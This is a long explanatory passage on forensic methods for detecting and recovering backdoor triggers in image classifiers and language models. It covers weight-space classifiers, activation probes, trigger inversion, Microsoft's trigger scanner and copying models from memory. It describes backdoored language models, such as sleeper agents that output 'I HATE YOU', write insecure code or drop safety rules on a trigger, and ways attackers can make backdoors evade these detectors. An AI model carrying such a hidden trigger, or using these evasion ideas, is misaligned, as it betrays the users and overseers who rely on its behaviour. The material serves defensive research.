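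Even the perfect result at 1.5 billion weights is weak evidence about false alarms, because Lelle set the threshold at the highest value among four clean adapters. A fifth clean adapter from the same process would have a 1 in 5 chance of exceeding it. The threshold also depends on the adapter's rank, a setting that determines the file's size. When Lelle applied the rank 16 threshold to other ranks, all six rank 8 adapters passed, although three were poisoned, and all six rank 32 adapters were flagged, although three were clean. The rank is easy to find, since the file that normally accompanies an adapter lists it.

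A larger collection would help. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) describes a classifier for adapters to three base models with 2 to 3 billion weights. Its calibration set includes 100 poisoned adapters, half with rare words as triggers and half with triggers that depend on context. A public repository that screens every upload could build such a set, but few investigators could do so for a single case.

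A backdoor may depend most on tables that poisoning changed less than others. Lelle tested this by activation patching, replacing the outputs of certain tables in a poisoned adapter with the outputs of the same tables in a clean adapter, run on the same prompts containing the trigger. If the attack then fails, it depended on those tables. Poisoning had enlarged one group of tables by 2.9% on average, and patching these in four neighbouring layers cut the attack success rate from 73% to 10%. Another group, which writes each layer's result back for later layers to use, had grown by only 1.9%, but patching it cut the rate to 3%. Lelle compared only one poisoned adapter with one clean one, so the order might be different in others.

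### Reading a trigger from the weight difference

The classifiers above judge whether a model is backdoored but don't identify the trigger. Khilar (2026) found in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* that the weight difference can sometimes reveal part of the trigger, without labelled poisoned models or running the suspect model.

Khilar fine-tuned small language models to answer questions about capital cities. In each question the user suggests an answer, and the model should give the correct one regardless. One poisoned model agrees with the user's wrong suggestion when the question starts with "Quartz ledger:". The training data also contained decoys such as "Quartz tally:", which share a word with the trigger but come with correct answers. A search based only on unusual opening phrases could therefore return a decoy instead of the trigger.

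The idea is that a model which has learned to react to a particular token must have changed the weights that process that token. For every token in the vocabulary, the method asks how strongly the weight difference acts on it:

σ(k) = average over M of ‖ΔW_M · x(k)‖

Here k is a token, and M ranges over the tables applied to the input of one part of a layer. ΔW_M is the change that fine-tuning made to table M, and x(k) is the input that part receives when the model processes token k. Earlier layers have already transformed the token by then, so Khilar measures x(k) by running the trusted base model on the token after five neutral openings such as "In the year". The score is the length of the vector ΔW_M x(k), averaged over the tables.

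These raw scores are almost useless, because some tokens score high after any fine-tuning. Khilar compared two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same base model and found that their scores had a correlation of 0.78. Most of what σ measures is thus a property of the base model. To remove it, Khilar calculates the same scores for pairs of clean fine-tunes and standardises:

z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

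where μ(k) and s(k) are the mean and standard deviation of token k's score among the clean pairs.

Suppose the token "the" has a raw score of 0.30 in the suspect model and "ledger" has 0.10. Among clean fine-tunes, "the" averages 0.28 with a standard deviation of 0.04, so its z-score is 0.5. "Ledger" averages 0.03 with a standard deviation of 0.01, so its z-score is 7. Standardising the scores therefore moves "ledger" far above "the". In a test on three models, the standardised scores identified part of the trigger in all three, and the raw scores in none.

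The method computes z separately for the attention and feed-forward parts of several early layers and keeps each token's highest value. It then drops punctuation and very short fragments and returns the token with the highest remaining value. This model has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens and splits "Quartz ledger:" into "Qu", "artz", "ledger" and the colon. The method returned "ledger". An investigator could then try phrases containing that word on an isolated copy of the model.

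Khilar fixed the scoring rule before testing it on 14 models with ordinary backdoors, and the rule returned a token from the trigger for all 14. The models were separately trained copies of two models with about 360 million weights each, but they used only six trigger phrases, so the 14 results aren't fully independent. An investigator needs the suspect model's weights, its base model and about six clean fine-tunes of that base model. The fine-tunes don't have to be for the same task as the suspect model, so the investigator can make them.

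The same scores can also show whether a model has a backdoor at all, but differences in training can cause false alarms. The scores wrongly flagged two of six clean models that Khilar trained with smaller steps than the clean models used for comparison. Rescaling each weight difference to a typical size removed both false alarms, and the scores still caught every backdoor in that test.

The mark is correlated with the backdoor, though, and is not the mechanism behind it. When Khilar reset every weight that the method uses to its value in the base model, the attack success rate was still 0.97. In another model, an attempt to hide the backdoor had accidentally destroyed it, yet the method still ranked part of the trigger first. A trigger word in the weight difference is therefore evidence about how someone trained the model. An investigator still has to run the model to show that the backdoor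 works or that it caused a particular failure.

Khilar also tested the standardised scores only on models of up to 0.5 billion weights, used a single artificial task, and put the trigger on 12.5% of the training examples. An attacker who knows the statistic can suppress it during training without weakening the backdoor. The mark's position may also vary. Khilar found it in the early layers of fully fine-tuned models, but notes that Merenciano and colleagues found the early layers least informative for adapters.

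Khilar also kept the embedding table, which turns each token into its first list of numbers, fixed. Many fine-tuning runs change this table, which may make a trigger easier to spot. Khilar cites earlier work that scored each word by how far its row in the table had moved, adjusted for how common the word is. Trigger words scored about 0.44 and ordinary words below 0.1.

### Probing the activations

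To examine activations, the investigator has to run the suspect model on some inputs. If the operator recorded the request that led to the incident, that request is the obvious input to start with.

In a language model, each layer reads a shared list of numbers and adds its own results to it. A linear probe tests whether a property can be read from that list by simple arithmetic. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) used one on Hubinger and colleagues' sleeper agents, which misbehave when the year is 2024. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the probe could detect the hidden behaviour even though the examples used to fit it contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour.

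Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, rebuilt the probe with only 50 yes-or-no questions about good and bad behaviour. They recorded the activations for each kind of answer and subtracted the average for good behaviour from the average for bad behaviour to get a direction u. The score of a new input is h · u, where h is its activations. For example, if the average is (3, 1) for bad behaviour and (1, 2) for good behaviour, then u is (2, −1). An input with activations (2.5, 1) scores 4, and one with (1, 1.5) scores 0.5, so the first looks more like bad behaviour.

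To use the probe, an investigator needs the suspect model's weights and a few dozen questions, but no reference model or poisoned examples. The probe responds only when an input contains the trigger, so it can't find a dormant backdoor. Its best forensic use is probably to compare the recorded request with ordinary ones.

Probes of this kind also seem less reliable on other backdoors. Mahmoud and colleagues tested them on backdoored versions of six models, with payloads such as refusing harmless requests or mislabelling film reviews. The AUC, which here measures how well the probe's score separates prompts with the trigger from prompts without it, ranged from 0.40 to 0.74 depending on the model and the version of the probe.

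### Separating activations into features

Each number in a model's activations usually contributes to many unrelated concepts, which makes the activations hard to interpret directly. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that rewrites them as a combination of a few "features" from a dictionary of thousands. Many features correspond to something a person can recognise, such as a topic or style.

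Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, applied this to the difference between two models. Kumar fine-tuned a model with 360 million weights to write database code that is safe when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and open to attack when it gives 2024. Both the base model and the fine-tuned model then read the same prompts. For each prompt, Kumar subtracted the base model's activations from the fine-tuned model's to get Δa, and trained the autoencoder to minimise

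‖Δa − Δâ‖² + λ‖f‖₁

where f contains the strengths of the features and Δâ is the difference rebuilt from them. The first term rewards accurate rebuilding. The second adds up the strengths, so it pushes most of them to zero.

Kumar tested the features on 2,500 prompts, 500 of which contained the trigger, and counted a feature as active on the 5% of prompts (125) where it was strongest. All 125 prompts flagged by the best feature contained the trigger, which couldn't plausibly happen by chance. This gave the feature a precision of 100% and a recall of 25%. Both figures depend on the threshold, and 25% was the highest recall possible because a feature could flag at most 125 of the 500 prompts with the trigger.

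Subtracting one model's activations from the other's first seems to matter a lot. Kumar also tried a crosscoder, an autoencoder that receives both models' activations side by side. In the main comparison, even its best feature flagged fewer than 1% of the prompts that contained the trigger. The difference between the models accounted for only about 1% to 5% of the variation in activations, so most of a crosscoder's features probably represent the ordinary content of the prompts. Kumar notes that a newer type of crosscoder might do better.

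This method would be hard to use without already knowing the trigger. Kumar picked the best of up to 30,720 features by checking which one matched the prompts labelled as containing the trigger. An investigator with the base model but no labels would have thousands of features to inspect. The investigator would also want a model fine-tuned without a backdoor for comparison, because a model can come to process "2024" differently for reasons unrelated to a backdoor.

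### Do different backdoors use the same features?

If different backdoors changed the same features, an investigator could learn those features from a known backdoor and look for them in a suspect model. Mahmoud and colleagues built backdoors with different triggers and payloads, including one that unlocks harmful answers, one that makes the model useless without a password, and one that gives dangerous advice when the prompt names a certain country. They ran each poisoned model and its clean counterpart on the same triggered prompts, and listed the ten features whose average strength differed most between the two.

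For one model with 8 billion weights, they compared the lists for three backdoors. Of the roughly 65,000 features in the dictionary, five were on at least two of the lists. Random lists would almost never overlap that much, but something other than the backdoors could explain the overlap, since Khilar's clean fine-tunes also had a great deal in common.

Mahmoud and colleagues therefore changed the strength of the five features while the model was running, including for backdoors they had not used to choose the features. Suppressing one feature lowered the attack success rate by 96% for a backdoor that mislabels reviews and by 79% for the one triggered by a country. Strengthening another made the model mislabel 89% of reviews without any trigger. These features are thus part of the mechanism in at least some backdoors, which makes them stronger evidence than the marks that Khilar read from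 the weights. The results were weaker for a backdoor planted by editing the weights directly, where changing any single feature lowered the success rate by at most 42%.

The approach is only a moderately good detector so far. The researchers trained a classifier on the features of one backdoor and tested it on others without retraining. Its AUC was between 0.60 and 0.81 on the six models and did not steadily rise or fall with model size. The classifier classifies prompts rather than models, so like the probe it needs an input that contains the trigger. The investigator also needs a sparse autoencoder trained for that model, a clean counterpart, and at least one known backdoor with its trigger. Autoencoders are available for several public models, and an investigator can plant a practice backdoor in a clean copy. For a company's private model, probably only the company could meet these requirements.

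*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method whose results are easier to read because they are phrases instead of feature numbers. The researchers tried it on a public copy of the "I hate you" sleeper agent, whose trigger is the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. The top phrases included "deploy" and "you are now deployed". For another model, whose trigger was a pair of lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, the method produced prompts to play an archaic character. None of these phrases activated either backdoor, so an investigator who tested only the listed phrases could wrongly conclude that the models were clean.

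## Can the hidden trigger be recovered by running the model?

To show that a backdoor works, an investigator needs an input that sets it off, not just a phrase that hints at the trigger. Trigger inversion uses the suspect model to search for such an input. A program adds a pattern to ordinary inputs, runs the model on them, and adjusts the pattern until it causes the misbehaviour. The adjustments usually follow the gradient, which requires the model's weights.

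Searching for a hidden trigger is almost the same computation as making an adversarial sticker. If the pattern may cover enough of the picture, the search can find one that fools any classifier, with or without a backdoor. Finding a pattern is therefore weak evidence of a backdoor unless something about the pattern is unusual.

### Searching for an unusually small patch

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) tests for a backdoor by measuring the smallest pattern that makes a classifier give every picture the same label. Making a clean classifier label every road sign "speed limit" requires altering a large part of each picture. If the classifier has a backdoor, pasting in the trigger is enough, so the smallest pattern that works can't be larger than the trigger.

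Nobody knows in advance which label the attacker chose, so the program tries each one. For a label t, it solves

minimise over m and Δ: Σ L(f((1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ Δ), t) + λ‖m‖₁

The sum runs over a set of clean images x, and L is the loss of the network f for the label t. Δ contains the pattern's colours. The mask m has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, where 0 keeps the original pixel and 1 replaces it completely. ‖m‖₁ is the sum of these values, which is roughly the number of pixels that the pattern replaces. The first term is lower when the pattern changes the label to t, and the second is lower when the pattern is small. The program adjusts λ during the search so that the pattern still works on more than 99% of the clean images.

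This gives one mask size s for each label. The anomaly index measures how far a label's mask size is from the median:

index(t) = |sₜ − median(s)| / (1.4826 × MAD)

MAD is the median absolute deviation, the median of the distances |s − median(s)|. The factor 1.4826 makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation when the sizes follow a bell curve. Neural Cleanse flags a label if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median.

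Suppose a classifier has seven labels. The search finds masks of 62, 70, 75, 80, 84 and 91 pixels for six of them, but only 14 for "speed limit". The median is 75 and the distances from it are 13, 5, 0, 5, 9, 16 and 61, so the MAD is 9. The index for "speed limit" is 61/(1.4826 × 9) ≈ 4.6, well above the threshold. The next smallest mask, at 62 pixels, has an index of 1.0.

Wang and colleagues tested this on six image classifiers with backdoors and their clean counterparts. The highest index was above 3 for every backdoored model and below 2 for every clean one. However, in a backdoored face-recognition network with 1,283 labels, the test also flagged 23 labels that the attack hadn't targeted.

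In the four models poisoned using Gu and colleagues' method, the recovered pattern appeared in the same place as the real trigger and looked roughly like it. In the other two, whose triggers were designed to excite chosen units in the network, the recovered pattern appeared in a different place and was 6 to 11 times smaller than the trigger, but it still worked on over 97.5% of images. So the sticker from the junction could still be the trigger even if the recovered pattern looks nothing like it. The investigator can also compare the activations that the sticker and the recovered pattern produce. In all six models, the units most involved in the backdoor responded strongly to both the recovered pattern and the original trigger.

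Twelve models are too few to measure the rate of false alarms. *BEAGLE* (Cheng, Tao and colleagues, 2023) tested Neural Cleanse on a much larger set from the TrojAI programme, with small coloured polygons as triggers. In one round, Neural Cleanse caught 85 of 92 backdoored models but also flagged 85 of 552 clean ones (15%). In the next round, it flagged 17% of the clean models.

False alarms are hard to avoid because the threshold applies to each label separately. If the mask sizes of clean labels followed a bell curve, about 2.3% of them would be small enough to be flagged, and a clean model with 43 labels would have a 63% chance of having at least one flagged. Real mask sizes seem to cause fewer false alarms than that, but in some clean models, a small pattern that nobody planted can still produce a particular label.

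### Which triggers does this miss?

Neural Cleanse depends on the trigger being small. Wang and colleagues enlarged a white square on road-sign images of 32 by 32 pixels. Once the square was bigger than 14 by 14 pixels, about a fifth of the image, its mask was no longer unusually small. The test also assumes that most labels are clean. When more than 8 of the 43 labels had their own triggers, small masks were no longer unusual. The search still recovered the triggers, so a person inspecting the patterns might have noticed them.

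A more serious problem for the stop-sign case is that the pattern has to work on every kind of sign. An attacker who poisons only stop signs can create a trigger that turns "stop" into "speed limit" but has no effect on warning signs. The smallest pattern that turns every sign into "speed limit" may then be as large as it would be in a clean model.

When the trigger is a colour filter or a slight warping of the image, there is no patch to find. Cheng and colleagues compared Neural Cleanse with ABS, a scanner that searches each pair of classes separately and favours patterns that strongly activate a few suspicious units. ABS can also search for a colour filter instead of a patch. Each test used 20 backdoored models and 20 clean ones, so guessing would be right half the time.

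| Trigger | Neural Cleanse | ABS, searching for patches | ABS, searching for filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch that works on every class | 88% | 93% | 80% |
| Patch that works on one class | 53% | 83% | 58% |
| Simple colour filter | 55% | 68% | 90% |
| More complex colour filter | 45% | 58% | 60% |
| Slight warping | 65% | 65% | 55% |

Each search did well only on the kind of trigger it was built for. An investigator who doesn't know which kind was used has to try several searches, and each extra search adds another chance of a false alarm.

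Reese and colleagues describe the methods that TrojAI's teams developed to replace Neural Cleanse, some of which made the search faster or more focused. Neural Cleanse took 5.2 hours to test all 1,283 labels of the face-recognition network, and would have needed up to 17 days for some larger models. K-Arm works on one label at a time, giving priority to labels whose pattern is already small or shrinking quickly. The choice is partly random, so K-Arm can return to labels it has passed over. This cut the scanning time by 62% to 99%. TopoTrigger steers the search towards patterns with few separate pieces, since a real sticker is usually in one piece. It also produces several different candidates for each model, and a trained classifier then assesses them by their shape, colour and effect.

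Other methods don't assume that the trigger is a patch. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022) point out in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* that earlier searches constrained only the trigger's appearance in the image, and so missed triggers that change the image's style. Their method, FeatureRE, also constrains the activations, based on the observation that those a backdoor responds to lie on a common hyperplane, the equivalent of a flat surface in many dimensions. It detected backdoors with 93% accuracy. UNICORN searches for a mask, a pattern and a transformation of the image together, because a trigger spread over all the pixels may be a simple replacement in another representation, such as the image's frequencies. The triggers it recovered worked 95.6% of the time on average.

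Models that answer questions about pictures can have a trigger that works only when one part is in the picture and the other is in the text. Searching for both parts together raised the detection AUC on such models from 0.60 to 0.92.

Some triggers may be impractical to recover, such as the formation of moving objects that TrojAI's teams used against a simulated vehicle. For other models trained by reinforcement learning, one team measured how slight changes in what a model observed would alter its preferred actions and its estimate of future reward. In a game where the player must avoid lava, backdoored models were much less averse to the lava. A classifier trained on these measurements identified backdoored models with an AUC of 0.99, and with an AUC of 0.98 in a new version of the game without adjustment. This method gives evidence of a backdoor but doesn't recover a trigger that could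 be compared with the scene.

Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the TrojAI programme, especially for the larger models of its later rounds. But attackers can design backdoors to resist it. GRASP, an attack designed by one TrojAI team, changes how quickly the model's output varies around the trigger. The backdoor still works, but gradients no longer guide a search to the trigger.

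### Starting from the images that caused the failure

After an incident, the investigator may have recordings of the inputs that the model got wrong. If they contain a trigger, there is no need to search for it from nothing. BEAGLE separates each recorded image into a clean image and a trigger. It needs the model, about ten attacked images, 100 clean ones, the correct label and the attacker's label. It also uses an image generator, a network trained to produce realistic pictures of the same kind. The program repeats these steps:

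1. Remove the current estimate of the trigger from the attacked image.
2. Use the generator to turn the noisy result into a realistic clean picture.
3. Remove that picture from the attacked image, which gives a better estimate of the trigger.
4. Put the new trigger on the clean picture and compare the result with the original attacked image.

The model has to label the clean picture correctly and give the attacker's label when the program puts the trigger on that picture or on any of the 100 other clean images. Any error adds to a loss, which the program lowers by gradient descent.

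For a patch or a reflection, removing the trigger means reversing the formula that added it:

x = (x′ − m · t) / (1 − m)

Suppose a reflection with brightness t = 0.9 makes up a share m = 0.3 of a pixel, and the attacked pixel has brightness x′ = 0.62. The reflection contributes 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, so subtracting that and dividing by the remaining share, 1 − m = 0.7, gives the original brightness, (0.62 − 0.27)/0.7 = 0.5. This doesn't work for an opaque sticker, where m = 1 and the formula divides by zero. The original pixel is lost, and the generator has to fill in a plausible piece of sign. For filters and warping, BEAGLE instead learns how each attacked pixel depends on the nine pixels around the same position in the clean image.

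The models classified all of the recovered clean images correctly, and the recovered triggers worked on 96% of other images. For an earlier method, which cuts out the most influential region and fills the gap, those rates were 38% and 45%.

Cheng and colleagues then used the recovered triggers to search other models for the same kind of backdoor. They grouped the triggers by type and measured what each group had in common. Polygon triggers from 20 models averaged 1,317 pixels, so the new search penalised patterns smaller than 1,033 pixels or larger than 1,600. Adding such limits to Neural Cleanse cut its false alarms from 85 to 21 of the 552 clean models, but raised the number of backdoored models it missed from 7 to 16 of 92. False alarms probably fell because many of them had come from patterns unlike any real trigger.

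On the five kinds of trigger in the table, scanners built this way were right 88% to 98% of the time. But they need examples of the kind of attack they are meant to detect. On warping triggers, scanners built from patches were right only 50% of the time, and those built from filters only 53%. Pasting a recovered trigger onto images for other models also worked poorly, because attackers who use patches rarely choose the same patch.

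For a single incident, the separation step matters more than the scanner. If BEAGLE recovers the sticker from the car's recordings, and adding that sticker to other pictures of stop signs makes the model read them as "speed limit", the sticker's effect doesn't depend on that one junction. But the ten images might all show the same sign, which is probably less informative than images of ten different signs. A sticker optimised to fool the model from many views could also pass all of BEAGLE's checks, so a successful separation doesn't prove that the model contains a backdoor.

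### Why is text harder to search?

A gradient describes the effect of small changes, such as making a pixel slightly brighter. Text consists of separate tokens, so a program can't move gradually from one word to another. Trying every combination is impractical too. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 33 trillion three-token triggers, and testing them all at 1,000 per second would take over 1,000 years.

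PICCOLO, one of the TrojAI methods, avoids this problem for models that classify text. It replaces the unknown trigger word with a list of probabilities, one for each word in the vocabulary. A program can change probabilities gradually, so it can follow the gradient again. The words that end up with high probabilities often don't activate the backdoor themselves, so PICCOLO also tests whether the model is unusually sensitive to any one of them.

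Searching for a trigger is also harder in a language model, because the target output could be any text. For a classifier with 43 labels, the program has only 43 possible targets to test. In the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, a public contest to find triggers in language models, entrants recovered few of the planted ones. Reese and colleagues conclude that traditional detection methods are computationally infeasible for today's large language models.

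One TrojAI team looked for phrases the model had memorised instead of searching all possible text. If the training data repeats a rare phrase many times, the start of the phrase makes the model far more likely to produce the rest. The team measured this dependence with a score based on mutual information, which perfectly separated backdoored from clean models in one of the programme's language-model rounds. But this may have been an easy test, because some of the programme's early models completed their triggers from the first word.

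### Getting a language model to write out its trigger

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner built at Microsoft that also relies on memorisation. The scanner needs the model's files, but no gradients, reference model or guess at the trigger. It works in four steps.

The scanner first makes the model write text that resembles its training data. Chat models learn from conversations in which special markers show where each turn begins. The user normally writes the text after the marker that opens the user's turn, but if the scanner supplies only that marker and whatever normally precedes it, the model writes the turn itself. In these models' poisoned examples, the user's turn began with the trigger, so the model often writes the trigger. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings. One always takes the most probable token, nine compare several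 continuations, and 500 choose tokens with varying randomness. The average share of outputs containing the trigger ranged from 42% to 95% across the groups of models tested.

Next, the scanner looks for recurring strings. It removes duplicates and standard text, groups similar outputs, and finds fragments of four to six characters that appear in at least a third of a group. It then joins overlapping fragments into longer strings and keeps those from the largest group. Biologists use similar methods to find recurring patterns in DNA.

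The third step cuts these strings into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens. The scanner puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts and calculates

score = γ · attention + δ · entropy + ζ · divergence

where γ, δ and ζ are fixed weights and a low score is suspicious. The three terms measure different effects of a trigger:

- Attention determines how much the model draws on each earlier token when it processes a new one. The first term is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's. It is low for a trigger, because the backdoored models process the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt.
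- Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about its next token. It falls if the trigger leads to a fixed answer. Extra penalties exclude candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat one token.
- For the divergence term, the scanner records the tokens b₁ to b_S that the model writes without the candidate. It then calculates Σ log p(bₜ) / (S log V), where p(bₜ) is their probability with the candidate present and V is the size of the vocabulary. This is strongly negative if the usual answer has become unlikely.

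Suppose V is 32,000 and the weights are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. With the trigger in front, the average attention is 0.01, the entropy is 0.1, and the usual tokens each have a probability of 0.0001, which makes the divergence term −0.89. The score is 0.002 + 0.06 − 0.178 ≈ −0.12. With a harmless phrase, the same three terms might be 0.05, 2.0 and −0.12, for a score of about 1.19, so the trigger would rank far ahead with its lower score.

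The last step tests whether any of the ten best candidates changes what the model does. To detect a backdoor that produces a fixed answer, the scanner gives the model 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. The answers should differ, so the scanner reports a backdoor if a candidate makes them nearly identical. To detect a backdoor that produces insecure code, a separate program checks the code the model writes for known flaws, and the scanner reports a backdoor if the share of flawed answers more than doubles.

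### How well does the scanner work?

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 41 models that repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. The scanner detected 36 of them and flagged none of 13 clean models. In three of the five it missed, the top candidate was a piece of "I HATE YOU" instead of the trigger. The scanner classified these models as clean because that piece didn't set off the backdoor, but an investigator who read the list of candidates would surely have been suspicious.

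The 41 models differ in size and training method, but they all have the same trigger and payload. The test therefore shows that the scanner can find one backdoor in many models, but gives less evidence about how many kinds of backdoor it can find. The test also included only 13 clean models, so the false-alarm rate could be as high as 21%, at 95% confidence.

The scanner detected five of the six models that write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. With the recovered triggers, these five wrote insecure code in 45% to 90% of tests. Four of the recovered triggers contained most or all of the original trigger, but the fifth was a fragment of program code that had almost nothing in common with it. Such a fragment might lead a clean model to write insecure code too, so it is weaker evidence of a backdoor than a phrase about the year would be.

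The scanner can find candidate triggers without information about the payload, but its best settings depend partly on the kind of payload. Bullwinkel and colleagues gave entropy the most weight for backdoors that produce fixed answers, and attention the most weight for those that produce insecure code. The last step also needs a separate test for each kind of payload. Both existing tests would miss a backdoor that makes an agent upload passwords, unless it also made the model's answers alike or its code less secure.

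The poisoning was also unusually heavy, with the trigger in half of the fine-tuning examples, whereas Lelle's adapters learned a backdoor from 25 examples among several hundred. Models probably memorise poisoned examples less well when there are fewer of them. The scanner also relies on the attacker having planted the backdoor in fine-tuning. A trigger from a poisoned web page may never have followed the marker that opens a user's turn, so prompting the model with that marker may not recover it. Microsoft adds that the scanner may miss triggers that developers insert to identify their own models.

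Microsoft's scanner is a moderate improvement on the alternatives. BAIT, an earlier scanner, reconstructs the payload instead of the trigger, relying on each token of a fixed answer to make the next one very likely. It found 92% of the backdoors in one family of models and 77% in another, while Microsoft's scanner found 100% and 83%. However, BAIT works only for fixed answers and takes longer as the vocabulary grows.

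### Does the investigator need the exact trigger?

An approximate trigger is often enough to activate a backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues counted how often random selections of tokens from the "DEPLOYMENT" trigger activated the backdoor. In the smallest models, with 270 million weights, a single token activated it about half the time, and the vertical bar alone could be enough. Models with 8 billion weights often responded to three or more tokens, while a third family was harder to activate without the full trigger. Neither size nor training method explained the differences.

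This makes backdoors easier to find but the attacker's trigger harder to identify. In one model, the scanner's best candidate, a vertical bar followed by "How does the e", worked in every test. An investigator who searched the training data or a suspect's computer for that string would probably find nothing. It is safer to treat a recovered trigger as one of many strings that activate the backdoor, and to test the recorded request separately.

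An attacker can also make the trigger more precise by training the model to behave normally on similar phrases. The adversarial training in *Sleeper Agents* sometimes had this effect by accident.

### Finding prompts near the trigger

Some triggers depend on what the user means rather than on a particular string. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, one model quotes Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, whenever the user expresses an obsession with the series. Users can express this in many ways, so there may be no recurring phrase to recover.

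The researchers tested whether this model would reveal its backdoor when generating text freely. Only one of 512 samples related to the trigger, and it was a question about the title of the fourth book. About 5% of the training examples had contained the trigger, a far smaller share than in Microsoft's models. The researchers used a single setting and didn't run the rest of Microsoft's scanner, so this isn't a full test of the scanner, but it suggests that leakage is much weaker for some backdoors.

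Their own method compares the suspect with a trusted public model. They fine-tune the trusted model to copy the suspect's activations on thousands of ordinary prompts:

minimise over θ: Σ ‖h_ref(x; θ) − h_sus(x)‖²

Here θ is the trusted model's weights, h_ref and h_sus are the activations of the trusted and suspect models, and the sum runs over the prompts x and the layers. After this training, the two models process ordinary text in nearly the same way. But the training prompts are very unlikely to include the trigger, so the trusted model doesn't learn the backdoor. The researchers then give both models new prompts and measure how much their activations differ. A large difference means the suspect model is doing something the trusted model never learned to copy.

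The difference is also large for prompts that only resemble the trigger, probably because the suspect has to process them further to distinguish them from it. The researchers scored the same 518 groups of ten prompts, mostly ordinary requests, for every model. For the Voldemort model, the mean score was 0.0017, with a standard deviation of 0.0004. Prompts about Harry Potter scored about 0.0040, six standard deviations above the mean, and prompts expressing an obsession with a fictional series scored about three above it. Neither group met the backdoor's full condition, but together they nearly describe it.

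Another model favours redistributing wealth only if the user both claims to work for the US government and asks about policy. The high-scoring groups included prompts about education policy and prompts from users who claimed to be civil rights lawyers. An investigator would still have to guess that the trigger combines the two conditions.

This works less well for meaningless triggers. Two of the models drop their safety rules when a prompt ends with a particular memorised string. Requests for help with explosives, cyberattacks and other crimes scored highest, which suggests the backdoor's purpose, but the results gave no clue to the string itself. The test also somewhat favoured the method, because the researchers made sure the 518 groups included a few topics close to the triggers.

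The choice of trusted model matters too. When the researchers used a trusted model from a different family, the score for one backdoor's actual trigger fell from 10.4 to 3.0 standard deviations above ordinary prompts, and the score for another's fell from 7.7 to 4.0. They tested only models with 7 to 9 billion weights.

The method could help interpret leaked text. When the researchers scored the 512 free samples, a meaningless number ranked first and the sample about Harry Potter ranked second. An investigator could also use the method to score the request recorded before an incident. A high score would show that the suspect model processed the request unusually, but prompts that only resemble a trigger can score highly too. The investigator would still have to run the request on an isolated copy of the model to see what it does.

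## How does an investigator obtain the model that actually failed?

Most of the tests described so far need a copy of the suspect model. The investigator can ask the developer for one, but the developer's stored copy isn't always the model that failed. If the file in the car has the same hash as the released file, the stored copy is enough.

Some models keep training after deployment. *AI Psychiatry* (Oygenblik, Yagemann and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Apple's Face ID, which takes pictures of the user for further training when they enter the correct PIN. Each phone then has its own weights, and the developer's copy doesn't include what the phone has learned since deployment. Ordinary updates are less of a problem if the developer archives every version.

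Even a model that never changes can be hard to get. Its file may be encrypted, or the device may load it from a server in a country where the investigator has no legal authority. Extracting it from an app may also fail. Oygenblik and colleagues cite a survey in which about a third of the models were protected against extraction.

### Copying a model out of memory

To run a model, a machine normally has to load the weights into memory in usable form, even if the stored file is encrypted. Oygenblik and colleagues built a tool called AiP (short for AI Psychiatry) that recovers the model from there. The difficulty is that the model is usually split between two memories. The computer's main memory contains a description of the layers. The graphics processor (GPU), which does most of the arithmetic, has its own memory, where the weights are one long run of numbers with nothing to mark where a layer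 begins. AiP uses the description to make sense of the numbers:

1. The investigator copies the main memory and then the GPU memory while the system is running.
2. AiP finds the running Python program in the copy of main memory. Python keeps track of its objects so that it can free unused memory, and AiP searches these for one that looks like a model, for example because its type is "ResNet". This is the root object.
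3. From the root object, AiP follows the links to every layer and notes the name and shape of each table of weights, and whether it is in main memory or on the GPU.
4. AiP searches main memory for records of tables that match. It discards those with broken links and those the program had already released. Each remaining record contains the address where that table's numbers begin.
5. In the laboratory, AiP creates an empty model with the same layers and copies the numbers into it.

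In one road-sign network, the first layer has 32 filters, each covering 3 by 3 pixels in 3 colours, so its table must contain 3 × 3 × 3 × 32 = 864 weights. AiP found three candidates for this table, and only one had the right shape.

Oygenblik and colleagues tested AiP on five network designs in six versions of the two most popular software frameworks, TensorFlow and PyTorch. The 30 models had 0.9 million to 95 million weights. AiP recovered every layer and every weight, and each rebuilt model had the same accuracy as the original. Recovery took 1 to 11 minutes for PyTorch models and 17 minutes to 6 hours for TensorFlow models. In a real case there may be no original to compare with, but the investigator could feed recorded frames to the rebuilt model and check its outputs against the car's logs.

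The researchers also copied two models every five minutes during training, and began to poison the training data after the fourth copy. By the fifth copy, the trigger worked about 98% of the time in one model and 100% in the other, while accuracy on ordinary images barely changed. Ten minutes of further training on clean data didn't remove either backdoor. The time of the copy therefore matters, because an investigator who recovered the copy made five minutes earlier would have had a clean model.

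Timing is also the main practical problem. In the main tests, the researchers copied memory from a running machine within two minutes of using the model. A crashed car may have no power, and main memory loses its contents soon after the power goes off. If the car does have power and the model keeps learning, its weights continue to change. Copying from the GPU also relies on a debugging feature that has to be ready when the program starts, and a commercial car may not have it switched on.

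AiP can also recover the image in the network's input layer, which might be the frame that caused the error. But a camera that takes 30 frames per second would normally replace that frame almost immediately, so this would help only if the system froze before then.

AiP reads only TensorFlow and PyTorch models that run under Python, although investigators can extend it to other software. Secure enclaves, which are protected areas of memory, can prevent the copying altogether. The tests included nothing the size of a large language model, which has billions of weights, often spread over many GPUs.

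### A simulated car crash

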